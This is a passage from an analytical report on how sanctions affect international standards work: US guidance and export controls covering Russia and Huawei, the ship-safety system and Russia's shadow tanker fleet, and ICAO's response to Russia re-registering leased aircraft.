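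The matter stayed unsettled for several years. According to a note published with OFAC's *License No. DPRK-2015-323913-1* (2016), the American Petroleum Institute asked for clarification and received a reply in 2014 that seemed to weaken the 2012 guidance. ANSI applied again in 2015, and OFAC answered separately for each embargoed country between 2016 and 2018.

OFAC confirmed to ANSI in March 2016 that Americans could take part in ISO and IEC standards work involving Sudan, and in July it confirmed the same for Iran (ANSI, 2016). It did so while recognising that standards institutes in embargoed countries help to write these standards and later adopt them as national ones. This largely removed the doubt about government agencies. For North Korea, OFAC instead gave ANSI a specific licence, which applies only if ANSI complies with its terms.

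None of these answers concerned Russia, but in March 2022 ANSI extended the same approach to Russian participants. In a second letter to ISO's members, dated 22 March, Mujica (2022) passed on ANSI's advice that Americans could continue to work with Russians if the process remained open and the information they shared was neither proprietary nor controlled.

An American engineer may sit on an ISO committee with Russians, propose wording, comment on drafts and vote, even if Russia is likely to adopt the resulting standard. The engineer may not show the committee a company's confidential design or any technology that needs an export licence. A private technical meeting with one Russian company falls outside the open process on which ANSI's advice is based. The permission covers only writing the standard, and does not let an American company sell a sanctioned factory the equipment it needs to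 meet the standard or advise the factory on how to use it.

Applying OFAC's guidance on Iran to Russia was fairly safe. The United States had an almost complete embargo on Iran, whereas its 2022 sanctions on Russia, though very broad, targeted particular banks, companies, people and sectors. Work that was lawful with Iranians should therefore have been lawful with most Russians. Export controls were a bigger risk, because OFAC's guidance does not cover them and the US Department of Commerce had tightened them sharply on the day of the invasion.

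By 22 March 2022, the European Commission had not given ISO a final answer. Mujica told members that Commission officials had only indicated informally that Europeans could take part in technical work when Russians were present.

ANSI still publishes the Treasury guidance for its members in *Federal Government Activities*, but neither ANSI nor ISO can promise participants that prosecutors will agree with it. After the earlier dispute, ISO concluded that its process was "robust in light of sanction law issues", yet it told individuals and companies to decide for themselves whether to take part. Cautious employers can keep their engineers away from meetings they may legally attend, as some American companies did when Huawei came under export controls.

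### Huawei and US export controls

On 16 May 2019 the Department of Commerce added Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and 68 of its affiliates to its Entity List. Anyone supplying a listed company with goods, software or technology subject to US export rules needs a licence, which Commerce usually refuses. "Technology" includes technical knowledge that engineers share in conversation. The Treasury's guidance did not cover these controls, because Commerce runs them under a different law.

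The export rules do not restrict published information. This protected much of the work of 3GPP, the partnership that writes the specifications for mobile networks, because it posts its working papers on an open website. Drafts that only committee members can read are less clearly "published", and engineers' answers to questions in informal conversation are not published.

The listing also worked in only one direction, limiting what Americans could tell Huawei but not what Huawei could tell a standards committee. A Huawei engineer could therefore present a proposal at a meeting where the American engineers were afraid to explain their objections.

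Some organisations reacted within days. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US professional association, publishes journals and writes standards, including the one behind Wi-Fi. In late May 2019 it told its journals not to use Huawei employees as peer reviewers or editors, because people in those roles see manuscripts before publication. The limits applied only to the journals, so Huawei's staff could still attend IEEE standards meetings and comment on drafts. Chinese scientists protested, and Haixia Zhang of Peking University resigned from two IEEE editorial boards. IEEE lifted the limits on 2 June, after the US Commerce Department clarified the rules. The Wi-Fi Alliance, which certifies Wi-Fi products, also restricted Huawei's participation that May and reversed its decision within days.

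American companies remained cautious for much longer. ANSI wrote to Commerce on 6 June 2019 that it believed the Huawei measures did not affect open and unrestricted standards work. But that opinion could not protect a company from prosecution, and a wilful breach of the export rules can bring a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison. Some companies told their engineers to hold back from technical discussions that involved Huawei. No public count seems to exist of the meetings they missed or the proposals they withheld, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

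Commerce changed the rules for standards work several times:

| Date | US measure | Companies covered | Effect on standards work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2019 | Entity List entry | Huawei and 68 affiliates | No exception for standards work |
| 20 May 2019 | Temporary general licence for 90 days | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Allowed contact needed to develop 5G standards in recognised bodies |
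| 19 August 2019 | Renewed temporary licence and an advisory opinion | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Dropped the 5G permission and left companies to rely on the general freedom to share published information |
| 18 June 2020 | Interim final rule | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Let companies share lightly controlled technology to develop or revise a voluntary standard |
| 9 September 2022 | Interim final rule | All companies on the Entity List | Added software and some encryption technology, and covered more kinds of standards work |

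The first permission covered only 5G, so it did not help American engineers on committees for other technologies. After its removal in August 2019, companies again had to judge for themselves whether each exchange counted as published. When Commerce announced the June 2020 rule, it said it wanted to ensure the listing did not stop American companies from contributing to standards. Huawei took part in so many committees that a company avoiding it would have had to give up much of its own influence.

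The 2020 rule covered technology that is not on the US export control list, or is there only for anti-terrorism reasons, the lightest form of control. More sensitive technology still needed a licence. The rule also left out other listed Chinese companies, such as the camera maker Hikvision, although an American engineer might meet several of them on one committee. Only the September 2022 rule solved that problem, more than three years after the Huawei listing. ANSI welcomed it in *New Commerce Rule Supports U.S. Stakeholder Participation in International Standards Setting* (2022) as a way for American companies to join the full range of international standards work. Commerce kept the exemption when it revised it again in July 2024.

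The exemption removes only the licence requirement that comes from the Entity List. Other US controls apply to Russia as a whole, and an American engineer who works with a listed Russian company must still comply with them. ANSI's condition that shared information must not be "controlled" therefore matters in meetings with Russians.

### Influence and adoption

A country's seat on a standards committee matters little if other members ignore its delegate or if the country stops using the committee's standards. Russia has lost some influence since 2022, but the evidence on whether it still adopts international standards is mixed.

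Russia's influence was modest to begin with. It led 11 of ISO's several hundred committees, and by its own account, its record was four adopted standards in a year. It has since lost its ITU posts and, for reasons that are unclear, its place on the ISO Council. At least some of its committees also stopped meeting for a time. The secretariats it still claims are not in fields of great strategic value.

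Much of Russia's effort now goes into cooperation with individual governments. The Russian Standardization Institute's 2025 news consists largely of meetings with partners such as China, Turkey, Uzbekistan, Sudan and Zimbabwe. Shalaev said in January 2026 that Russia had signed agreements on standards and measurement with 26 states in three and a half years, according to TASS's *РФ планирует в 2026 году передать фонд национальных стандартов в Иран и Вьетнам* (2026). He also said Russia had given its collection of national standards to more than 20 countries, including Mongolia, North Korea and several African states, with Vietnam and Iran to follow. Recipients are free to apply the standards, but the transfers do not show that they do. Russia began handing over its standards in 2021, so the 2022 sanctions cannot be the original reason for the transfers.

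Russia and its neighbours still draw on international standards in at least one important industry, electric power. A committee of post-Soviet states, including Kazakhstan, Armenia and Uzbekistan, writes common standards for the industry under a Russian chairman. In October 2026 it was working on 23 drafts, six of them based on IEC standards, according to RusCable's *Межгосударственный технический комитет по стандартизации «Электроэнергетика» приступил к разработке 14 новых ГОСТов* (2026). The committee also approved plans for 14 more standards, some of which will draw on IEC texts.

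These figures come from one committee, while Russia issues more than 1,500 standards a year. The IEC texts may also be older editions, and a country does not need influence at the IEC to copy them. Still, a country gains a lot from testing electrical equipment the same way its suppliers and customers do, so it is not surprising that the practice has survived in this field.

Russia has chosen a different course for high-speed railways. Shalaev told Parlamentskaya Gazeta (*Антон Шалаев*, 2026) that about 30 new standards would cover the infrastructure for projects such as the planned Moscow–St Petersburg line. He said Russian engineers had studied foreign work, including China's, but insisted that they had borrowed none of the standards because Russia wanted technological leadership. He had an obvious reason to stress independence when speaking to a parliamentary newspaper. Standards written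 in Russia may still contain much the same technical requirements as foreign ones.

Russia is also trying to build a regional alternative. In January 2026, the secretariat of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which includes China, India, Iran and Russia, discussed closer work on standards with Shalaev (SCO, 2026). The heads of the members' standards institutes later met in Moscow for the first time and approved a plan of 143 measures for 2026–2027, including a shared database of standards (Vestnik Kavkaza, *Первая встреча ШОС по стандартизации прошла в Москве*). The plan could eventually draw work away from ISO and the IEC. For now China has good reason to prevent that, since it holds one of the six permanent seats on the ISO Council and would have less say over Western markets through a regional body.

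It is now harder to know whether Russian products meet the standards their makers claim to follow. ISO does not certify products or companies. Private firms do most certification, and several Western ones left Russia in 2022, so foreign buyers have to rely more on Russian certificates.

Huawei's experience was almost the reverse of Russia's. It remained one of the largest contributors to the 5G specifications and one of the largest holders of patents on them, but it lost equipment customers. In July 2020, for example, the British government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and ordered them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. British operators continued to use the 5G standard that Huawei had helped to write, buying equipment that met the same specifications from other suppliers.

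In 2022 the wireless consultant Chetan Sharma warned in Axios that geopolitical tension could split the wireless industry into separate systems. The main mobile standards have not split so far. When 3GPP began technical studies for 6G in 2025, Huawei and its American competitors took part.

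## Ship safety rules and the sanctioned tanker fleet

Ships need certificates far more than most industrial products do, since a tanker without valid ones may be unable to buy insurance or enter a foreign port. Russia is one of the world's largest oil exporters and sends much of its oil by sea, so sanctions on that trade put heavy strain on the system that keeps ships safe.

### The four layers of enforcement

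Since IMO cannot enforce its own treaties, four other parties check ships:

1. The flag state gives the ship its nationality and must survey and certify it.
2. A classification society checks the hull, engines and steering, first during construction and then at regular surveys. A ship that passes is "in class". The society often issues the flag state's certificates as well.
3. An insurer covers the harm a ship may do to others, such as an oil spill. Most owners of large ships buy this cover from a protection and indemnity (P&I) club, a mutual insurer that shipowners run together.
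4. Port state control officers can inspect and detain the ship in a foreign port.

Each layer depends on the others. In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2022), James Kraska, a professor at the US Naval War College, describes what happens when a classification society withdraws a ship's class. The certificates the society issued for the flag state become invalid. The owner may also lose insurance, because many insurers and lenders accept only ships in class with a leading society. Many ports will then refuse the ship.

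The flag state is often the weakest layer of ship safety oversight. The Russian shipping news site PortNews notes that no binding international framework governs ship registration. Each country sets its own conditions, and many run open registries, which register foreign owners' ships for a fee. Some leave registration to a private company. Sanctions first affect the private classification societies and insurers, which often know more about a ship than its flag state does and stand to lose money or reputation if it sinks.

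### The expulsion of the Russian Register

The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) is a private association of the leading classification societies and writes minimum technical standards for them. On 11 March 2022, its council expelled the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping, a member for more than 50 years. In a statement that appears in Maritime London's *IACS Council withdraws Russian Register’s membership of IACS* (2022), IACS said that it has its seat in Britain and had to comply with British sanctions, and that after taking outside legal advice it judged the Russian Register's membership "no longer tenable". The statement did not cite a particular sanctions rule or claim that Russian surveys had become unsafe.

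The charter required at least 75 per cent of members to agree. IACS then had twelve members, so nine votes were enough, and the Russian, Chinese and Indian societies together could not have blocked the decision. IACS did not say how each member voted.

Three days later the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping called the decision "illegitimate" and contrary to the IACS charter, but did not say which provision the council had broken. Its reply, *Information (instruction) for shipowners following the IACS Council decision* (2022), argued that its certificates remained valid because flag states authorise societies to issue treaty certificates, and 68 of them recognised the Register. Most of the world's roughly 150 classification societies were outside IACS, it argued, and the treaties gave no privileges to ships classed by IACS members.

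This was largely correct about the treaties. But insurers and lenders can be stricter than the treaties, and many require IACS class. The eleven remaining IACS members cover more than 90 per cent of the world's merchant shipping, according to Kraska. He also reports that the Russian Register classed about 78 per cent of Russian-owned or Russian-controlled ships. Lloyd's Register and the Norwegian society DNV soon withdrew from Russia, but DNV had classed fewer than 4 per cent of these ships. The Russian Register's expulsion affected far more of the Russian fleet than the departure of Western surveyors did.

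Kraska expected the damage to build up slowly, as certificates expired and insurance became harder to find. He admitted in June 2022 that Russian shipping traffic had so far fallen by only about 6 per cent.

### Insurance and port inspections

Western insurers stayed in part of the Russian oil trade. From December 2022, the G7 countries and the EU let their companies ship or insure Russian crude bound for other countries if the buyer paid no more than a set price. To carry oil sold above that price, shipowners needed insurance from elsewhere, or a document that looked like proof of it. Ro Marine, which presented itself as a Norwegian insurer in Oslo, issued certificates to 255 ships, 76 of which have since turned out to have links with sanctioned trade, according to The Maritime Executive's *Your Papers, Please* (2026). Norway charged Ro Marine's owner and managers in 2025 with forgery and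 running an illegal insurance business.

In 2022 the United States and the EU closed their ports to Russian-flagged ships. Governments also began to sanction individual ships. By April 2026 the EU had listed 632, cutting them off from European ports, insurance, fuel and tugs.

When a port bans a dangerous ship, its inspectors can no longer check that ship. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding, through which 28 maritime authorities in Europe and Canada coordinate port state control, suspended Russia from 20 May 2022 "until further notice" but still lists it as a member. Russian ships remained subject to inspection, but sanctions left very few to inspect. *Port State Control*, the group's annual report for 2025, records only four inspections of Russian-flagged ships that year. Russia also belongs to the Tokyo and Black Sea agreements on port state control, and neither seems to have suspended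 it.

Russia is on the Paris group's grey list, between the white list for good flags and the black list for bad ones. The group takes a flag's inspections over three years, *N*, and a tolerated detention rate, *p*, of 7 per cent. A flag is on the grey list if its number of detentions lies between

*Np* − 0.5 − 1.645√(*Np*(1 − *p*)) and *Np* + 0.5 + 1.645√(*Np*(1 − *p*))

Inspectors checked Russian ships 83 times in 2023–2025 and detained them five times. For 83 inspections, the limits are about 1 and 10 detentions. With so few inspections, either a good flag or a fairly bad one could have had five detentions. A flag with fewer than 30 inspections in three years gets no rating, and Russia will soon fall below that number if inspectors check only four of its ships a year.

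The Paris group also rates classification societies, and it puts the Russian Register in its top category, with DNV and Lloyd's Register. In 146 inspections of ships with the Russian Register's certificates over the three years, officers never detained a ship and held the society responsible. This supports the Register's claim that its standards did not fall after the expulsion, but only weakly, because the worst ships it certifies have good reason to avoid European inspectors.

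### The shadow fleet and the Phoenix

Journalists and officials call the tankers that carry sanctioned oil without Western services the "shadow fleet", but definitions differ. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a think tank, includes any ship that carries Russian oil abroad and has no owner or insurer in a sanctioning country. It counted 590 such ships between January 2024 and September 2025. Lloyd's List's *Shipping safety has become a casualty of economic sanctions* (2024) defines the fleet more narrowly, as ships that are at least 15 years old, have hidden owners, carry only sanctioned oil and use deceptive practices such as faking their positions.

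A ship can meet CREA's definition of a shadow tanker and still be in good condition, but 93 per cent of the shadow tankers carrying Russian crude in May 2026 were over 15 years old, according to *Vessels with false or unknown flags have virtually disappeared from Baltic Sea* (Kravtsev, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026).

The tanker now called the Phoenix has had at least eight other names since it was built in 2007, including Pacific Apollo, Varuna, Kiwala, Pushpa and Boracay. The Maritime Executive lists Hong Kong, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Gabon and landlocked Mongolia among its earlier flags. Britain sanctioned the ship in October 2024 and the EU in February 2025.

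In spring 2025 Estonia detained the tanker, which was named Kiwala at the time. The crew said it was registered in Djibouti, but Estonian officials could not confirm this. Djibouti then offered a temporary flag while the owner looked for another registry. Inspectors found 40 deficiencies, according to The Maritime Executive's *France Starts Trial of Shadow Tanker Captain Charged with Disobeying Orders*.

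By September 2025, the ship was back at the Russian oil terminal of Primorsk under the name Pushpa, though it was already listed in some databases as Boracay. Its crew claimed the flag of Benin, where it was not registered. After it passed through the Channel, the French navy intercepted it and took it to an anchorage near Saint-Nazaire. The Brest prosecutor said the crew could not prove the ship's nationality (Stargardter, 2025, *France investigates suspected 'shadow fleet' oil tanker anchored off coast*).

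The missing flag mattered legally because Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a warship board a vessel on the high seas if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the vessel has no nationality. The Chinese captain's lawyers argued that only China or the flag state could try him, because the ship had been in international waters. A French court still sentenced him in his absence to a year in prison, according to *CREA*, a Maritime Executive news report on the think tank's findings.

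France released the ship after a few days. In January 2026 it reappeared as the Phoenix, with a registered owner in the Seychelles and a genuine Russian flag, and it has since carried more Russian crude to China. The Estonian and French officials had done their jobs, but neither country's officials had the power to keep an unsafe or stateless tanker out of the trade permanently.

One technical standard, IMO's identification scheme, worked throughout. It gives every large ship a number that stays with it for life, even if the ship is renamed. The Phoenix has kept the number 9332810, which made it possible to identify the Kiwala in Estonia and the ship off Saint-Nazaire as the same vessel.

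### How many ships fly false flags

The Phoenix was an extreme case of a common pattern. CREA found that 72 sanctioned ships that later joined the Russian registry had changed flag every three to four months on average. Owners often had little choice but to change flags. Under Western pressure, Barbados and Palau removed all sanctioned shadow ships from their registries, and Panama cut its number by almost two-thirds from May 2025. The Insider's *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers have switched to the Russian* reports that the EU sanctioned the company that managed shadow ships' registrations in the Comoros and Gambia. Many ships removed from lax but genuine registries then sailed under false flags.

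Several counts of false-flagged ships exist, and each covers a different group. IMO's figures, which PortNews explains, include all ship types and trades. Windward, a maritime data company, counts only tankers, by the flag they broadcast. Its figures appear in Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration*. CREA counts only shadow fleet ships that carry Russian fuel. Its latest results are in CREA's *Russian flag refuge* (2026) and The Kyiv Independent's *Europe's crackdown halves shadow fleet ships sailing under false flags, report says*.

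| Ships counted | Date | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ships that falsely flew a country's flag in the preceding year | April 2026 | 529 | PortNews |
| All ships listed under a false flag in IMO's database | November 2026 | 587 | PortNews |
| Tankers worldwide that broadcast a fraudulent flag | First quarter of 2026 | 290 | Riviera |
| Shadow ships with Russian fuel and a false flag | October 2025 (the peak) | 101 | The Kyiv Independent |
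| Shadow ships with Russian fuel and a false flag | End of June 2026 | 45 | The Kyiv Independent |
| Ships in the Russian registry | January 2025 | 280 | CREA |
| Ships in the Russian registry | End of June 2026 | 382 | CREA |

Schuler (2026), in *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*, describes the change from 529 to 587 falsely flagged ships as a rise of nearly 11 per cent. The comparison is rough because the first figure covers one year and the second is a running list. Part of any rise may also come from better reporting by the almost 40 governments that have complained of misuse of their flags. More worryingly, 356 of the 529 ships had no classification society, according to Marine Insight's *IMO Identifies 529 False-Flagged Ships Ahead Of Key Legal Sub-Committee Meeting*. With neither a valid flag nor a classification society, those ships had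 lost at least two of the four layers.

The fall from 101 to 45 is consistent with IMO's figures, because Russia-linked ships are only part of IMO's total. Sailing under a false flag had become riskier because European navies and coastguards had begun to board tankers without proof of nationality, and authorities detained 13 in European and British waters in the first half of 2026. RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* describes Russia as falling back on its own registry once it had no other options.

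CREA counted 107 ships that joined the Russian registry between January 2025 and June 2026. Of these, 93 were already under sanctions, and more than half had previously flown a false flag. The number joining each month peaked at 25 in December 2025 and fell to three in June 2026, partly because of a draft Russian decree that would limit the age of ships joining the registry. CREA's total of 382 ships presumably covers only some types, since Russia's merchant fleet is several times larger.

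Russian-flagged ships still carried only 11.2 per cent of Russia's seaborne oil exports in the first quarter of 2026, according to KSE Institute (2026), a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics. False flags also remain in use. On 1 December 2026 an EU naval force boarded the tanker Soufia 1 in the Arabian Sea and confirmed that it was stateless.

### Has shipping become more dangerous?

Lloyd's List argued in July 2024 that sanctions had put 30 years of progress in tanker safety at risk. It cited the insurer Allianz, which had linked shadow tankers to more than 50 accidents. In 2023 the empty tanker Pablo exploded off Malaysia, killing three of its crew, and nobody could trace any insurance. In July 2024 the Ceres I, a tanker with a history in the Iranian oil trade, collided with another tanker near Singapore, and both caught fire.

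Allianz also reported that the world lost 27 large ships in 2024, the lowest number on record. The figure was 35 in 2023 and more than 200 a year in the 1990s, according to MarineLink's *Shadow and Dark Fleets* (2025).

These findings can be reconciled because the shadow fleet is too small to have much effect on the world total. IMO expects about 65,000 ships to need insurance certificates under a new liability treaty, which gives a rough size for the world fleet. If 27 losses a year were spread evenly over 65,000 ships, a group of 590 would lose one ship about every four years. Even if shadow tankers sank ten times as often, they would lose two or three a year, and the world total would still be lower than in 2023. The low total is therefore good evidence that ordinary shipping remains safe, but it is almost no help in judging the safety of the shadow fleet.

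The count of 50 accidents is not much better evidence. Old ships have more accidents under any owner, so these tankers should be compared with tankers of the same age that trade legally. The count probably also mixes minor engine failures with fatal explosions.

Port inspections also miss most sanctioned tankers, which sail past Paris group ports without calling. The group itself warns of this gap. Its officers detained ships after 2.99 per cent of inspections in 2019, 3.49 per cent in 2021 and 4.27 per cent in 2022. The rate was 4.18 per cent in 2025, when they ordered 688 detentions. The shadow fleet does not easily explain the rise, which began before the invasion, and the rate had already been close to 3.9 per cent in 2016 and 2017. In 2025 officers detained ordinary oil tankers after 2.7 per cent of inspections, compared with 6.8 per cent for general cargo ships.

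The clearest harm so far concerns who pays after an accident. In July 2026 the sanctioned tanker Caroline Bezengi lay partly submerged off Oman, apparently leaking oil, with probably 800,000 to a million barrels on board. It flew the flag of Cameroon, and its registered owner seemed to be a letterbox company in a Shanghai apartment block. Semafor's *Abandoned Russian shadow-fleet tanker leaks oil off Oman* reports that the ship was not thought to have war risk insurance, so Oman would initially have to pay for the clean-up. Some sources blamed a Ukrainian mine, so bad maintenance may not have been the cause, but if the ship had been properly insured, Oman could have billed the insurer.

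### How the IMO responded

The Democratic Republic of the Congo first raised false registrations at the IMO in 2017, when it reported about 73 ships, according to IMO's *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*. The problem therefore predates the 2022 sanctions. The IMO's Legal Committee began writing guidelines in March 2025 and planned to finish them in 2027, but it approved them in April 2026. This speed suggests how worried governments had become.

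The result, IMO's *Guidelines on the Registration of Ships* (2026), is soft law. It describes itself as a voluntary tool for governments to use at their discretion, and it adds no duties to existing treaties. A registry that follows it will do the following before it accepts a ship:

- obtain proof that the previous registry has deleted the ship
- check the IMO number and the official record of the ship's past flags and owners
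- confirm class and insurance with the organisations said to have provided them
- screen the owners, managers and lenders against UN sanctions and "relevant national sanctions lists"

The guidelines also call for governments to confirm deletions promptly when another state enquires, and to provide a website where anyone can check whether a certificate is genuine. These steps should help honest registries with few staff. They would have made it harder for the Phoenix to move from one weak registry to the next, and a public Benin website could have shown within minutes that the ship's last flag was false.

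But criminals who run a fake registry will not follow IMO's advice. The guidelines also do not stop Russia from accepting the Phoenix, because each government decides for itself which national sanctions are "relevant". Members did not fully agree even on whether to mention national sanctions, according to LISCR (2026), the American company that runs Liberia's registry. Liberia had proposed a broader text with roles for coastal and port states, and the committee left a single combined set of guidelines for later. IMO published the guidelines only in June 2026, so the 587 false flags in its November count are not evidence that the guidelines have failed.

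The committee's April meeting took place during two wars. Two members, evidently Ukraine and Russia, blamed each other for the danger to ships in the Black Sea. The committee noted their statements but took no action. It then continued with its agenda and welcomed four more ratifications of a treaty on compensation for chemical spills. Other IMO work has fared worse, notably the emissions rules that governments postponed in 2025 under American pressure.

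The other war was in the Gulf, where attacks on ships around the Strait of Hormuz had stranded vessels and their crews. LISCR reports that the IMO's governing council held an extraordinary session and that IMO began to plan an evacuation. The plan used the strait's traffic separation scheme, a set of charted one-way lanes that prevents collisions. Since every ship's officers already knew the lanes, IMO did not need to negotiate a new route during a war. But there were reports of mines in and around the lanes, which a routeing standard cannot remove. The Legal Committee also recorded that nobody had a legal basis for charging ships a toll to pass. Members remained divided over whom to condemn, and the committee kept to practical steps for crews and safe navigation. In late November, a headline beside The Maritime Executive's *Tackling Fraudulent Registries Together* (2026) put the price of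 hiring a tanker to pass through the strait at over $1 million a day, a sign that IMO's work had not made the passage safe.

### One system or two

PortNews reports that eighteen maritime nations, including Greece, Japan and Britain, have warned of a two-tier shipping system, "one governed by rules, the other by opacity". The opposite view is that the rules have held for nearly all ships and sanctioned tankers are a small exception.

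There is considerable evidence for the second view. No state left the IMO over the war in Ukraine, although Russia lost its seat on the council in 2023. The Chinese, Indian and Western classification societies still work together in IACS. Even in the Russian oil trade, ships with Western owners or insurers carried 43 per cent of the seaborne volume in June 2026, according to CREA's *June 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (2026). Some of these ships may have broken the price cap, but the cap gave owners a legal way to carry Russian oil with proper insurance, and many used it.

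Sanctioned shadow tankers, however, carried 54 per cent of the volume, too much to call an exception within this trade. SOLAS still binds Russia and Cameroon, and nobody has proposed a rival code, but these ships differ in who checks them. Sanctions caused much of that difference. In 2022 they pushed Western classification societies and insurers out of part of the trade, and later pressure on open registries pushed some ships from a weak flag to none. Western governments may reasonably think that reducing Russia's income justifies this, but it makes shipping less safe, and coastal states such as Oman bear some of the added risk.

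Now that these ships are moving to the Russian flag, European navies can no longer board them as stateless. But *Under the Russian Flag* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, argues that Russia also loses its ability to deny responsibility for them. So far, that responsibility has had little practical effect. The gas carrier Arctic Metagaz, which had joined the Russian registry, suffered an explosion in the Mediterranean in March 2026 with 60,000 tonnes of Russian gas on board. Moscow sent no salvage team and left Libya, Malta and Italy to deal with the wreck.

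Still, a Russian-flagged tanker can have a real flag state, surveys by the Russian Register and state-backed insurance. That would restore three of the four layers, but all three would be under one government with a strong interest in continuing its oil exports. The fourth would depend largely on port inspectors in China and India, the main buyers of Russian crude.

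## Civil aviation safety rules in Russia and Iran

Airliners, like ships, need papers that foreign officials will accept. Aviation has stricter rules than shipping on who may issue them, and Russia broke those rules in March 2022 to keep hundreds of leased Airbus and Boeing jets. Iran, by contrast, has kept flying for decades with very little legal access to American parts.

### How countries recognise each other's aircraft

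The Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that created ICAO, spares countries from having to certify every foreign aircraft that lands. Recognition works in four steps:

1. A state enters the aircraft in its register. Under Article 18, an aircraft cannot have valid registrations in two states at once, although it can move from one register to another.
2. That state, known as the state of registry, issues a certificate of airworthiness, which confirms that the aircraft is fit to fly, and a licence for its radio.
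3. The aircraft carries both documents on international flights.
4. Other states accept the certificate, provided that the standards behind it are at least as strict as ICAO's.

An aircraft's certificate is reliable only if the aircraft is properly supervised. If engineers find a dangerous fault in a type of aircraft, the state of registry must make sure that airlines repair it. ICAO (2022) explained in a statement on double registration that these safety duties begin when a state registers an aircraft, and that a second registration puts the validity of the certificate in doubt. Each of the two authorities could also leave the supervision to the other.

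A state that uses its right to depart from an ICAO standard may lose automatic recognition for its aircraft. If an aircraft does not meet an international airworthiness standard, its certificate must list the shortcomings, and the aircraft may enter another country only with that country's permission. The right to depart from a standard covers only the technical annexes, so Russia could not have used it to avoid Article 18, which is part of the treaty itself.

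### The re-registered aircraft

Russian airlines leased much of their fleet from foreign companies, which kept the aircraft on the registers of Ireland and Bermuda, a British territory. After the invasion of Ukraine, EU sanctions required European lessors to end these contracts by 28 March 2022. Bermuda had suspended the certificates of some aircraft by 2 March. According to a paper that Russia submitted to ICAO, the Bermudan authorities notified Russian airlines on 12 March and the Irish authorities did so on 14 March.

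On 19 March the Russian government adopted Decree 411, which let airlines register aircraft leased from "unfriendly" countries in Russia without proof that they had left the foreign register. ICAO's *Infractions of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2022) quotes the transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, who told the upper house of parliament on 22 March that Russia had already transferred almost 800 aircraft. He said that without them Russia "would remain without aviation". Ireland and Bermuda refused to remove any aircraft from their registers unless the owner asked, so the aircraft were on two registers.

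The same document gives a smaller figure of 515 aircraft, worth about $10 billion, but it covers only those that belonged to Irish leasing companies. Reuters' *Russia asks UN aviation agency ICAO to ease sanctions over safety concerns* (September 2025) put the fleet that depended on indirect supplies of parts at more than 700 jets, mostly Airbus and Boeing. Neither figure shows how many aircraft still have two registrations. That number has probably fallen, because Russian insurers have paid some lessors for their lost aircraft since 2023, and an owner that has sold its aircraft in this way has no reason to keep it on a foreign register. AerCap, the largest lessor, received about $645 million for 17 jets and some spare engines in one such settlement.

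Russian airlines kept flying some of these aircraft abroad. ICAO lists eight flights between March and June 2022 by aircraft with suspended certificates. Two left Egypt for Moscow the day after the suspension, and the airlines may have been bringing those aircraft home. That cannot explain later flights to Tajikistan and Kyrgyzstan, or an Aeroflot flight from Sri Lanka in June, three months after Bermuda suspended the aircraft's certificate.

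Foreign governments could refuse to admit these aircraft, as China reportedly did in May 2022. Others let them in, perhaps because they needed Russian tourists or did not want to quarrel with Moscow. Each country thus decided for itself whether to accept the aircraft, instead of relying on mutual recognition.

### ICAO's safety warning

ICAO can warn its members about a safety risk, but it cannot ground an aircraft. On 28 March 2022 it asked Russia how the country ensured that aircraft had been removed from their previous registers before adding them to its own. Russia did not provide the evidence, and on 15 June ICAO issued a "significant safety concern", a formal finding that a state's supervision poses an immediate risk to international flights. A week later, a majority of the Council, ICAO's governing body, called on Russia to stop violating the Convention.

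In September 2022 ICAO made the warning public by placing a "red flag" beside Russia's name on its website. An anonymous expert told The Insider that Bhutan had received one in 2018. An ICAO spokesman quoted by Airways said that a red flag was a way to inform other countries, not a punishment, and that each country decides how to use the information. That autumn the ICAO Assembly, in which every member has a vote, condemned Russia in Resolution A41-2. ICAO sent the condemnation to all members (ICAO, 2023).

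The EU goes further and bans airlines it considers unsafe. Its June 2026 list included 22 Russian carriers, according to 24.hu's *Újabb légitársaságok kerültek fel az Európai Bizottság tiltólistájára* (2026). The ban has no practical effect while sanctions keep Russian airlines out of EU airspace. But if the sanctions ended, the 22 airlines would still have to satisfy European safety experts before returning.

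The Russian Federation's *ICAO Policies and Procedures for Assigning the Significant Safety Concern Status (SSC)* (2025) calls the warning political and objects that ICAO issued it without visiting Russia. ICAO's last full audit, in 2014–2015, gave Russia a score of 80.69 per cent for its safety supervision. But that was years before Decree 411, and ICAO had little need for an inspection to establish what the decree allowed. Russia's objection to the scope of the warning is stronger, because the warning covers the airworthiness of aircraft in Russia as a whole, including thousands that have only ever had a Russian registration.

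The warning was still in force in July 2025, when Russia asked the Assembly to rescind the 2022 resolution. ICAO does not appear to have lifted the warning since. In November 2026 Ukraine's government still accused Russia of operating aircraft without valid certificates, according to UNN's *Ukraine and its partners applied pressure*. But Ukraine is a party to the conflict, and its statement does not establish how many such aircraft remain.

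### Parts, airspace and accidents

Western sanctions also stopped sales of aircraft parts to Russia, and Boeing and Airbus ended their technical support in March 2022. Russian airlines now buy parts through intermediaries or take them from grounded aircraft. Not every part is available through such "grey" imports, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Parts that do arrive may lack the maintenance records that would prove they are genuine and show how long they have been in use.

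Russian civil aviation shows some signs of strain, but the country's regulator evidently still enforces some rules, even against an airline that carries large numbers of holidaymakers. In early 2026 the regulator audited Azur Air, found delays and cancellations linked to the airline's equipment, and restricted its operating certificate until 8 June, according to CAPA's *Russia FAVT lifts Azur Air AOC restrictions*. The regulator required maintenance audits and a smaller schedule before it lifted the restrictions.

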